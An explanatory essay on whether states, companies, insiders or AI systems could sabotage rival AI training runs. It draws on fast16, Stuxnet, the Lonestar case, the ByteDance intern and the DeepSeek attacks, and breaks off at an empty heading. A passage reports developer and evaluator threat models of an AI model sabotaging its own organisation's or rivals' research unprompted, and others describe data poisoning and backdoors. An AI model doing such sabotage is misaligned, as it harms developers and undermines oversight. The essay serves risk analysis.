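# Could AI systems or their developers sabotage rival training efforts?

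## What a training effort consists of and what counts as sabotage

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, able to write software, work through scientific problems and operate a computer on a user's behalf. Few developers build such models, and most are companies in the United States and China. Each new model takes months of work, large amounts of data and very large numbers of specialised chips, and developers compete to finish first. Sabotage of AI training means deliberately slowing or spoiling a rival's work on a model.

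Sabotage has become a more pressing concern because AI systems can now find weaknesses in software and write malicious code, so a developer's own product might help to attack its competitors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will also threaten to sabotage rival AI projects they fear, a stand-off they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Whether anyone could carry out such a threat depends first on which parts of a training effort can be attacked.

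### How developers make a frontier model

A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm repeatedly measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The final set of weights is the trained model. It is stored in computer files, so a thief can steal it by copying them.

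The work begins with data. Staff and hired data workers collect text, images and code from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form the network can learn from. The systems that do this, and that later deliver the data to the chips, make up the data pipeline. Much of the material comes from strangers, since anyone can publish a web page or code repository that a developer later collects. This makes data poisoning possible, where someone places material in training data to change what a model learns.

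Pre-training comes next and is the longest and most expensive training run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Some developers own these chips and others rent them from specialised providers. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips are housed in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and fast networks, so a training run also relies on utilities, chip suppliers and cloud companies that the developer doesn't control. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), an analysis of competition between states, treats data centres that train military AI as plausible targets. It lists their supply chains as one route for an attack, and suggests that a hostile state might stir up local opposition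 to the power and water projects they depend on.

During a run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can restart. The first training stage of OLMo-3 7B, a fairly small open model, ran for 1,413,814 steps and about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examined 20 checkpoints spread across it. Checkpoints limit the damage sabotage can do. If the machines fail halfway through, the developer loses the work since the last good checkpoint and the time it takes to get the machines running again. It loses the whole run only if the saved copies are also gone or spoiled.

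Post-training then turns the raw model into a useful one. People write example answers or rate the model's attempts, and further training rewards the good ones. This stage needs less compute than pre-training but much more human labour, though developers increasingly use artificially generated data in place of people. They may also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Checkpoints serve as starting points here as well. *EngGPT2* (2026), which covers a much smaller model, describes an intermediate training stage that ran on 64 chips for about a week. It produced several checkpoints, which were used both for testing and as the base for later stages. A fault introduced early can therefore persist through later stages. After testing, the developer builds the model into a product and releases it, or keeps it for internal use.

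A training run can be spread across many sites. *Agora* (2026) reports that the Pluralis team trained a model with eight billion weights between 14 May and 23 June 2026, partly on machines volunteered by the public. The run was tiny by frontier standards, and the team kept the first and last parts of the network on its own computers. Spreading out a run like this makes it less dependent on any one site, but it also deliberately lets strangers take part.

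Outsiders know little about large training runs. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 model releases on what their developers had disclosed about pre-training. All 41 were open-weight or open-source, so their developers were among the more forthcoming. Developers gave the size of the training data in enough detail to count for 37 releases, but they did so for the final run's compute in only two and for the length of development in only two. Developers who keep their weights private have little reason to publish more. Any outside estimate of what a week's delay would cost a leading company is therefore partly guesswork, as is any outside claim that a particular run finished late.

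### Sabotage, theft, competition and accident

Sabotage is deliberate, unauthorized interference with something a rival owns or depends on, such as its machines, data, software, power supply or staff, that makes its training slower or more expensive, or its model worse. Some acts have the same effects but aren't sabotage because they don't involve tampering. A company that buys up scarce chips or hires away its rivals' best engineers makes their training more expensive, and a government that bans chip exports may intend to do the same. Paying those engineers to stay and plant faults would be sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors draw a similar line when they discuss export controls under nonproliferation and sabotage under deterrence.

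Theft is distinct from sabotage. A thief who copies weights or methods may narrow a developer's lead, but the developer still has its model and its training run continues. The same is true when a company distils a rival's model without permission. Theft is relevant here mainly as evidence of access, since someone who could copy the weights might also have been able to alter them.

Criminal law also treats taking information and causing damage as separate offences. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, one offence is obtaining information from a computer without authorization, and another is damaging the computer. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A first offence of taking information for commercial advantage carries up to five years in prison. Intentional damage carries up to ten if the harm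 reaches certain thresholds, such as $5,000 of loss within a year. Since loss includes the cost of restoring systems, a stalled frontier run would pass that threshold almost at once. The statute also covers intruders who cause damage recklessly or accidentally. A thief who crashes a cluster while copying files could therefore be guilty of a damage offence without being a saboteur, because the crash wasn't the aim.

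The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), a treaty that requires its parties to outlaw computer crimes, has separate articles on intercepting data, damaging or altering data, and seriously hindering a computer system. Each applies only to acts committed intentionally and "without right".

Intent is the hardest part of sabotage to see from outside. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026), a paper on a small experiment run on rented consumer chips, lists what went wrong. A hosting provider ended one run early without warning, and the team had to restart it from scratch. The team's account ran out of money, which froze all their machines at once. One finished checkpoint was stranded on a computer nobody could reach, and a copy of another failed its checksum, a test of whether a copy matches the original. Any of these could be mistaken for an attack, but as far as anyone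 knows they were accidents, and the team recovered from most of them with saved copies and careful records. Large runs have far more parts that can fail, so a late or faulty run is very weak evidence of sabotage by itself.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harms to computer systems into three categories that fit the distinctions above fairly well: breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) for federal information security, means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and availability means timely and reliable access. Theft breaches confidentiality, corrupting data, code or weights breaches integrity, and cutting the power or jamming the network breaches availability. Sabotage covers breaches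 of integrity and availability, which also make up "damage" in US criminal law.

The categories sometimes overlap. Deleting every checkpoint destroys information, which is an integrity breach under the statute's wording, but its effect on the developer is a stoppage.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the three headings to AI and divides integrity attacks into what it calls model sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less efficient, and model subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. One form of subversion is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. Both count as sabotage on the definition above, because a company whose model secretly serves somebody else has a worse model, however well it scores on tests. But an attacker who plants a backdoor usually needs the rival to finish and release the model, while an attacker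 who wants delay would prefer that the rival never did.

Banerjee and Aarne think that integrity gets too little attention, and that companies already protect availability well because outages cost them revenue and customers. That seems right for products already on sale, but less obvious for training. Idle chips are expensive and developers surely notice them, but no customer complains when a training run goes five per cent slower. Banerjee and Aarne leave attacks that slow down training infrastructure outside their scope, but call them "quite plausible" in an intense arms race.

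### Who might do it

Four kinds of actor could sabotage a training effort: a state, a rival company, an insider, or an AI system acting without instruction. An AI system counts as the actor only when nobody instructed it to carry out the sabotage, so if a company orders its AI agent to attack a competitor, the actor is the company.

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers. States have money, skilled staff and patience, they can recruit employees inside a target, and they have sabotaged other technologies before. The risk of being identified deters them, because it could lead to diplomatic damage and retaliation. States also have legal cover at home that companies lack. The US computer-crime statute, for example, exempts lawfully authorised activity by American intelligence agencies. Such an operation is still sabotage, and the target's government can still treat it as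 a crime or worse.

Banerjee and Aarne's list doesn't include rival companies. They consider criminals who are after money, but set them aside because tampering with a model is much less profitable than stealing it or demanding a ransom. That reasoning doesn't rule out a competing developer, which could profit from the delay itself. But the company's staff can go to prison, its victim can sue, and the Convention on Cybercrime makes the company itself liable when a senior figure commits the offence for its benefit. It would also have to trust everyone involved to keep quiet. A government's record of attacking a hostile state's weapons programme is therefore very weak evidence of what a company would risk.

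Insiders already have access, so evidence about how well a developer keeps outsiders out is barely relevant to the risk insiders pose. They may act out of grievance or conviction, or they may work for a foreign intelligence service, in which case both the insider and the service need to be considered. Banerjee and Aarne consider insider attacks moderately likely and worry especially about executives, who can often override security controls.

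In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used "sabotage" to mean an AI model tampering, on its own initiative, with the systems or decisions of the organisation using it, in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning because it involves no human attacker, but also wider because it includes harm the model does by mistake. The company judged the risk from its Claude Opus 4.6 model "very low but not negligible". By August, Anthropic's next report instead had a threat model called "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. A low rating in either report covers what a model might do unprompted, not what people might deliberately do with it.

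Anthropic expected other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6, which would put its model to work inside rival companies. The *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, therefore includes sabotage of research inside other AI developers among eight pathways to harm.

Some evidence about one actor also applies to others. If an AI agent can break into a well-defended test network, any government, company or disgruntled engineer who controls that agent has gained some capacity to attack. Evidence about motive applies much less broadly. An agent that attacks on instruction has shown that it has the skill, but not that it would attack unasked.

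### What a successful attack requires

Sabotage succeeds only if four conditions hold: someone has a reason to try it, they gain access to something the training depends on, their act does real harm to the training, and the harm happens before the developer notices and fixes the problem. Success is therefore less likely than any one of these conditions. If each had a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24 per cent. The 70 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities.

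Evidence about access comes from past break-ins at AI developers, tests of AI hacking skill, and outside assessments of how strong an attacker the developers' defences could withstand. Public evidence is most plentiful on this question, but it is also easiest to overinterpret, because getting into a company's email doesn't show that an attacker could get into its training cluster.

Most of the evidence on harm comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupt data or computation and measure the effect on the model. Some also comes from accidental faults in real runs. Researchers can rarely afford to ruin a frontier-sized run, so most results come from smaller models, and applying them to larger ones requires further argument.

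More damaging sabotage tends to be harder to hide. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a loss of capability is relatively easy to spot through performance tests, and that a sudden change to the weights would stand out against the measurements developers record at each checkpoint. A drastic attack is therefore likely to be short, with the damage limited to what the developer can't restore from saved copies. Physical destruction is the exception, because a wrecked substation can stop a data centre even after the damage is discovered. For quieter attacks, the useful evidence is how long past sabotage went undiscovered and how well developers can check their own data, code and weights.

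Motive is the hardest of the four to study, because the people who know rarely publish. Researchers have to rely on the historical record, the law, and arguments about incentives, and they disagree about how strong the motive is. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals already have reason to threaten sabotage because one state might gain decisive power through AI, and they consider sabotage relatively easy. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to invest in degrading a rival's models at present, because they see no urgent race between the United States and China towards human-level AI and believe weapons development doesn't yet depend on it. They expect that to change. The disagreement is largely about what governments believe is at stake in the next few training runs, and a government could change its mind about that much faster than a developer could rebuild its defences.

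## Past sabotage of technical programmes and business rivals

Governments have sabotaged foreign weapons programmes, and a few companies have attacked their competitors' computers. None of the cases below involved training an AI model. The nearest equivalent is fast16, malware that falsified engineering calculations in the mid-2000s and was not publicly known until April 2026.

### fast16 and the falsified simulations

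The computer-security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of the malicious program fast16 (*fast16*, 2026) and dated its main components to 2005. The program altered the results of high-precision calculation software, whereas most malicious software steals data, spies on people or locks files until the owner pays. It also spread between computers on the same internal network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine would probably get the same wrong result. SentinelOne points out that a check on a separate, unaffected system would have exposed the tampering.

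SentinelOne couldn't say for certain which programs the attackers had in mind. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* identified two commercial packages, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes, materials and explosions. The tampering began only in simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material had reached a density that uranium reaches when an implosion weapon compresses it. From then on the software reported pressures well below the true ones. Symantec concluded that the attackers were almost certainly targeting nuclear weapons research.

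How this affected the research is mostly conjecture. In *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the journalist Zetter reports the view of David Albright, a physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that tracks nuclear programmes. Albright thinks the engineers believed their designs were failing and wasted time and money trying to fix a problem that didn't exist. SentinelOne had raised the possibility of catastrophic damage to real equipment, but Albright highly doubts that the false numbers ever led to that. His account seems more likely, since engineers don't usually build a design they think has failed.

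Nobody has heard from the engineers. Symantec says their reaction "remains unclear", and that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies in the results. One hint is that the attackers, who tailored the software to as many as ten versions of the simulation packages, seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers saw something odd, blamed the new version and went back to the old one, and that the attackers then added support for it. If that's right, the engineers noticed a fault but didn't recognise it as an attack.

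The evidence about who was behind fast16 is circumstantial but fairly strong. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed software that the agency's operators should leave alone if they found it on a target's computer, and the entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls fast16 almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. Zetter's article names the United States, Israel or another ally as the likely author. Albright is confident that the target was Iran, but he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security firm Antiy, treats the disclosure itself as a display of American power.

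The software went publicly unexposed for more than twenty years after it was written. Somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, in October 2017. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it there in 2019 but couldn't work out its purpose. He and a colleague worked it out only years later, when they used AI to analyse the code. Even in 2026, only one of VirusTotal's scanning engines flagged the file, and with little confidence.

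A training run is also a long calculation, and its owner also trusts the machines to do the arithmetic correctly. SentinelOne describes fast16 as a forerunner of attacks on very expensive computing work of national importance, which would include frontier training. But two differences favour an AI developer. According to Albright, Iran was by then relying on simulation without physical tests, so its engineers had little to compare the false numbers with, whereas a developer can test its model directly at each checkpoint. The fast16 attackers could buy and study the software packages they meant to corrupt, but much of a frontier developer's training code is private and changes constantly, so an attacker would need inside information and would have to keep updating it.

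### Stuxnet, heavy water and the measurement of delay

Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage by software, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at supersonic speed. The malware made some of them run in ways that wrecked them while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Zetter attributes it to the United States and Israel, and reports that a Dutch mole installed it in autumn 2007 after President George W. Bush approved the operation. It went undetected for about three years, until it spread beyond Natanz and began crashing other computers.

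SentinelOne says fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet. Zetter disagrees, because Stuxnet's developers were already registering internet domains for it in November 2005. She thinks the two were probably parts of a single campaign to slow Iran down and get it back to negotiations, and that neither was meant to be a single crippling blow.

Almost everyone puts the damage from Stuxnet at about 1,000 centrifuges. That figure comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a preliminary assessment by Albright's institute. Iran had replaced roughly that many in late 2009 or early 2010, but the institute had not examined the broken machines. This model, the IR-1, often broke anyway, so the estimate relies on more of them having broken than the institute expected.

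People disagree about how large this loss was. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the institute's February 2011 update, which compared the 1,000 centrifuges with the 9,000 deployed at Natanz, making the loss about 11 per cent. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, gives nearly the same proportion and says the attack didn't cripple Iran's ability to enrich uranium. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ uses a total of 5,000, which makes the loss 20 per cent, and calls the effect devastating.

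Estimates of the delay vary far more. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that internal Obama administration estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years. But a 2011 update from Albright's institute, quoted by Iran Times, said that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of low-enriched uranium, which Iran would have needed to enrich further for a bomb. The assessments differ partly because they measure different things. A plant can fall behind its expansion plans while its stockpile grows on schedule. According to USIP's *Iran’s Nuclear Setbacks*, the US government still thought in early 2011 that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about a year. Albright's institute thought six months was possible with preparation.

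The institute also thought the loss could matter more because Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in total. Iran had deployed 9,000 and had probably lost another 1,000 to ordinary breakage, so the 1,000 lost to Stuxnet left enough material for only 1,000 to 4,000 more. Damage is hardest to recover from when the victim can't easily replace what was damaged. An AI developer can restart a run from a checkpoint, so its hardest losses to replace would more likely be chips or power equipment than a few days of computation.

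A Second World War case had a similar outcome. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the equipment that concentrated heavy water at the Vemork plant in occupied Norway. German scientists wanted the heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, for an experimental nuclear reactor. The Germans discovered the damage that night and had little doubt that the Allies were responsible. The raid destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water, but the plant was producing again within months. The Germans gave up production there only after an American bombing raid that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying much of the remaining stock towards Germany. Historians still argue about how much this mattered, because the German project was small and never came close to a bomb.

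Open force has damaged Iran's nuclear programme more than secret sabotage did. After the strikes of June 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security judged in its *Post Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* that Israel and the United States had "effectively destroyed" the country's centrifuge enrichment programme, although some enriched uranium and uninstalled centrifuges survived. Secret sabotage may have delayed the programme, but more than fifteen years after Stuxnet did its damage, the programme was still large enough to be worth bombing.

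### Attacks on business competitors

The best court record of a company sabotaging a competitor comes from Liberia. Between October 2015 and February 2017, the phone and internet provider Lonestar suffered repeated denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic from large numbers of hijacked devices until real customers can't get through. Daniel Kaye, a British hacker for hire, carried them out. Avishai Marziano, the chief executive of Lonestar's main competitor, Cellcom Liberia, directed and paid for them, according to Lonestar's barristers at Brick Court Chambers in *Lonestar successful in first ever “cyber-attack” claim in the Commercial Court* (2023). Prosecutors said that Cellcom wanted to poach dissatisfied customers. The sentencing judge called the campaign a "cynical and financially driven attack", according to Bloomberg's *Hacker Gets 32 Months for Attacks on Liberian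 Phone Company* (2019).

Lonestar could easily tell that it was being attacked, but it was harder to find out who had ordered the attacks. *Lonestar Communications Corporation LLC v Kaye & Ors* (MacDonald Eggers, 2020), an earlier ruling in the case, records that most of what the company knew about the culprits came from criminal proceedings in Germany and the United Kingdom. The German court had convicted Kaye over attacks on a different company, Deutsche Telekom. Lonestar might never have learned who was paying Kaye if he had not also attacked Deutsche Telekom.

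The High Court in London found the three men and two companies liable. One of the companies was Orange Liberia, formerly Cellcom Liberia, which the Orange Group bought in April 2016, partway through the attacks. Lonestar claimed about $50 million but won $3.6 million in lost profits and $0.7 million in wasted expenditure, according to *Commercial Court delivers judgment in first ever cyber attack claim* by One Essex Court, whose barristers acted for Orange Liberia. Interest brought the total to $5.4 million, according to *Hackers for Hire* (Kell and Kingston-Splatt, 2023). Because Lonestar had turned down an earlier settlement offer that the court judged to be better than the award, it also had to pay Orange Liberia's legal costs from the date of the offer.

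The UK's National Crime Agency had put the damage at tens of millions of dollars, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Hacker Jailed for Attack on Liberian Telecoms Firm*. In *Lonestar Communications Corporation LLC v Daniel Kaye*, the trial judge, Foxton (2023), preferred Lonestar's records from the time, which showed serious effects only from mid-July 2016, to the account of its only factual witness, who said the worst effects began in October 2015. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Lonestar wins just under $4.5m for Orange cyber attacks* (2023) says that Lonestar hadn't kept technical data on the effect of many of the attacks, and that the court attributed most of its losses to its already weakening market position. An AI developer whose model came out late would similarly have to show how much of the delay came from sabotage and how much from the usual failed experiments and broken machines.

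The US Department of Justice's *New Mexico Man Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* describes a case with more mixed motives, in which a man directed computer attacks against the websites of former employers, business competitors and public services. The sentence also covered firearm offences, so its length is weak evidence of how courts punish commercial sabotage. Like Marziano's campaign, these attacks blocked services that customers used, so they were obvious to the victims. A quiet attack on a training run would involve secretly corrupting a rival's research, which neither attacker did. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has made an allegation closer to this, that an intern interfered with its model training, but he worked for the company he was accused of harming.

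Theft seems to reach court much more often than sabotage, although there is no reliable count to compare. In 2023, barristers on both sides of the Lonestar case described it as the first civil claim over a cyber-attack in the English courts. Disputes over copied trade secrets are routine in commercial litigation and can be worth far more. *Motorola Solutions, Inc & Anor v Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd & Ors*, an English case about enforcing an American judgment between two makers of radio equipment, lists $135.8 million in compensatory damages for stolen trade secrets and $271.6 million in punitive or exemplary damages. The compensatory damages alone are about thirty times what Lonestar won, though the companies were much bigger.

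Some of the difference is probably because theft leaves better evidence than sabotage. A thief has a copy, which a court can demand to see. In a 2026 case that Brick Court Chambers describe, a judge found that the defendants had secretly taken data from another firm's systems for their own competing business, and ordered them to hand over an image of it. A saboteur has no such copy, and the victim has to prove a loss from what didn't happen, such as sales it never made. Lonestar's experience won't have encouraged other victims to try. The scarcity of sabotage cases is therefore only weak evidence that companies rarely commit it. Theft is probably still more common, because unlike disruption it gives a company something it can use.

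### What can be inferred from the known cases

Luck played a large part in exposing the secret operations described above. Researchers learned of fast16 from a leak and an anonymous upload, Stuxnet spread further than its makers intended, and Kaye got caught for something else. Any list of known cases leaves out sabotage that nobody has noticed, which includes some of the most successful operations. The average time to discovery on such a list is also too short, because it excludes operations that are still hidden.

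Failed sabotage goes unrecorded too, so we can't conclude that sabotage usually works. Nobody has a reason to write about an attacker who gets into the wrong network or whose tampering changes nothing important. Suppose, as an invented example, that historians know of five successes and five failures. If only a tenth of successes come to light but half of failures do, the true totals are 50 successes and 10 failures, a success rate of 83 per cent. If the two discovery rates are reversed, the success rate is 17 per cent. Nobody knows the real discovery rates, so we can't work out the success rate from the known cases.

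Some famous cases of sabotage may not have happened. Thomas Reed, who had served on the US National Security Council under Ronald Reagan, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had let the Soviet Union acquire pipeline software with hidden faults. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported his claim that the software caused an explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. A sceptical column in the same newspaper quotes Reed calling it "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the likely region of the explosion, agreed that there had been one but blamed poor construction, according to The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*.

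Pchelintsev had an obvious reason to deny that the CIA had fooled his service, and Reed had a reason to tell a good story about his own side. Documents could settle the question, but Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), a post on the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified records, reported finding no primary sources and relying largely on Reed's recollections. It is safer not to count the explosion as successful sabotage.

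Victims aren't reliable witnesses either. Lonestar was suing for damages and overstated its losses, while states tend to understate theirs. After explosions at Natanz in April 2021, initial reports said the plant was unharmed, but Iranian officials later acknowledged damage to centrifuges, as The Intercept (2021) reported. Accounts of the cause and of Iran's capacity to recover also conflicted. There are few independent estimates. Albright or his institute produced the usual figure for Stuxnet, the most detailed account of what fast16 did to its victims, and the assessment of the 2025 strikes. He may well be right about all three, but they shouldn't count as three independent opinions.

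Still, one well-documented case is enough to show that this kind of sabotage is possible. The analyses of fast16 show that somebody built software to corrupt a technical calculation and kept adapting it, apparently for years. The entry in the leaked NSA file suggests that they used it on real targets. Stuxnet shows that such an operation can reach an isolated, well-guarded site and do physical damage there. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter that the expertise and human effort behind fast16 were "massive". Both operations were difficult and required precise knowledge of what the victims were running. A state might obtain that knowledge about a frontier developer, but it would have to start well before the training run it wanted to spoil.

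Secret sabotage at Natanz and Vemork caused delay, but the victims carried on. Delay may be more useful to an attacker in a commercial race than in a weapons programme. A setback of a few months that Iran could absorb might make an AI developer lose its lead.

There is much less evidence that a company could do the same. Marziano wanted to take customers from a competitor, and the campaign he paid for was crude and easy to notice. He also had to hire a stranger to carry it out, whose other crimes then led investigators to him. A company with an AI system that could do Kaye's job would not need an outside hacker, but its own staff would still have to give the orders and keep them secret.

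## Attacks and interference by people against AI developers

In the only public case of someone tampering with an AI developer's training itself, the person responsible was a ByteDance intern. In other cases, people have flooded a developer's services with traffic, broken into developers' suppliers and bombed a cloud company's data centres.

### Training: the ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, a graduate student who had interned there since 2021. It publicly confirmed the dismissal on 19 October, after posts about the case spread on Chinese social media. The company said he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, in Futurism's translation. It added that the interference hadn't affected its commercial projects, its online business or its large models.

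The posts had described a much bigger incident, involving more than 8,000 chips and a loss of over ten million dollars. ByteDance called this seriously exaggerated, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), an article from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. Some English-language reports repeated the larger losses anyway, and the figure was inflated in translation. Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project* gives the amount ByteDance denied as "tens of millions of dollars".

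An internal ByteDance notice on 5 November 2024 said that in June and July Tian, unhappy with how the team allocated resources, had written and altered code to attack a research project's training. Later that month a Beijing court accepted the company's lawsuit, which sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (TechNode, 2024). Chinese companies often sue employees, but suing an intern for so much is unusual, according to Insurance Journal (2024). A ByteDance insider quoted in 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) said the company had first left the matter to Tian's university, but sued because he kept denying responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. Tian admits that he went to the police, but says he never blamed anyone else.

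The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract. It rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of intern pay plus some of the company's legal costs, while Bloomberg, whose reporters saw a copy of the ruling, reported that he must also forfeit all his wages. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The court hasn't published its ruling, so outsiders can't tell how much damage it thought Tian had done.

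Tian gave his own version on a podcast that month, saying that another intern had been taking over colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had changed nothing. He said he therefore had a GPT model write a program that stopped or froze the other intern's jobs, used it about five times in roughly ten days, and never touched anyone else's work. He admitted that what he did was wrong and said he had apologised at a large internal meeting in July 2024.

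His former colleagues give a very different account in a document that began to circulate after the podcast. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a comparison of the accounts by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, describes their claims. They say the interference lasted from March 2024 until the end of July and first targeted LlamaGen, a small image-generation project that used no more than 100 chips. A fault there went away when a researcher downloaded a fresh copy of a component, but nobody found the cause at the time. The interference then moved to Goku, a much larger video-generation project.

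The colleagues say Goku's training at first broke down every day or two. Later it could hardly run for two or three hours without a failure, and eventually the measured error jumped so often that no experiment was worth running. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. It hadn't occurred to the engineers that one of the people looking for the problem might be causing it. Tian was in the group chat where they discussed the faults and attended some of their meetings, so he knew what they suspected.

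On 30 July the team found suspicious changes to the training software on one machine. Only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in to it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day. The next day a colleague found many files in Tian's personal folder that appeared designed to disrupt training. ByteDance's security staff then questioned him.

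The document names five people who were involved, including two joint first authors of the Goku paper, and 凤凰网科技 found the public profiles of three named witnesses consistent with the document. These people were there and have risked their reputations by speaking, but they are also the injured party, and no court is known to have upheld their detailed accusations. Tian has an even clearer reason to play down what he did. ByteDance's notice gives a period of about two months, which is hard to reconcile with Tian's ten days, and the company had little reason to exaggerate just after telling the public that the damage was limited. It seems likely that the interference lasted at least several weeks, but much less certain that it began as early as March.

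Tian was working on his own image-generation project, VAR. According to his colleagues, VAR and Goku had about the same number of chips when Goku started in April, but from June the company gave Goku priority, including for newly rented chips. If they are right that this was his motive, he was sabotaging a rival training effort within the same company. Tian denies it and says he was never short of chips.

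On all of these accounts, Tian didn't have to break in, and the damage was temporary. The project lost computing time and some months of its engineers' attention, but the Goku team went on to publish its paper. The affair didn't end Tian's career. He was the lead author of one of the best papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2024, and by October 2026 investors had put nearly $30 million into his new AI company.

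### Services: the attacks on DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek quickly became famous for R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost much less to train. On 27 January, with its app at the top of Apple's download chart, the company announced that it faced "large-scale malicious attacks" and restricted new registrations. The attacks didn't take the service completely offline, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek faces malicious attacks after surging in popularity* (2025), and existing users could still log in. The disruption lasted several days.

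DeepSeek didn't say what kind of attacks these were, but Chinese security companies that monitor internet traffic identified them as denial-of-service attacks, the method Kaye had used against Lonestar. NSFOCUS recorded three waves against one of DeepSeek's addresses on 25, 26 and 27 January, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*. Another company, XLab, dated the first attacks to 3 or 4 January, more than three weeks before DeepSeek's announcement. On 30 January, XLab saw at least two botnets (networks of hijacked devices) join in and the number of attack commands rise more than a hundredfold, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). The attacks were probably real, since two companies measured hostile traffic separately, though some of the trouble may have come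 from millions of new users arriving at once.

Nobody has publicly shown who was behind the attacks on DeepSeek. *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, stresses that American internet addresses were among the sources, but it also lists Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China itself. The BBC's *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* says the broadcaster could not verify the claim about American addresses. Even if true, the claim wouldn't prove much, because an address shows where a machine is, and someone on another continent may have hijacked or rented it.

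The botnets don't show who was behind the attacks either. Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025) identifies them as RapperBot and HailBot, which both grew out of Mirai, an older botnet. Mirai's code had leaked, so many groups could use it. A rival company could have paid for the attacks, but so could a government, an extortionist or someone who had lost money when DeepSeek's success sent American technology shares down.

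None of these reports mentions any effect on training. R1 was already finished, and a flood of traffic to a developer's website wouldn't normally disrupt a training run, because a training cluster doesn't need to handle requests from the public. It might still take engineers away from work on the next model. That would probably matter little to a large company, but DeepSeek was not a very large one.

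### Suppliers: Mixpanel and Mercor

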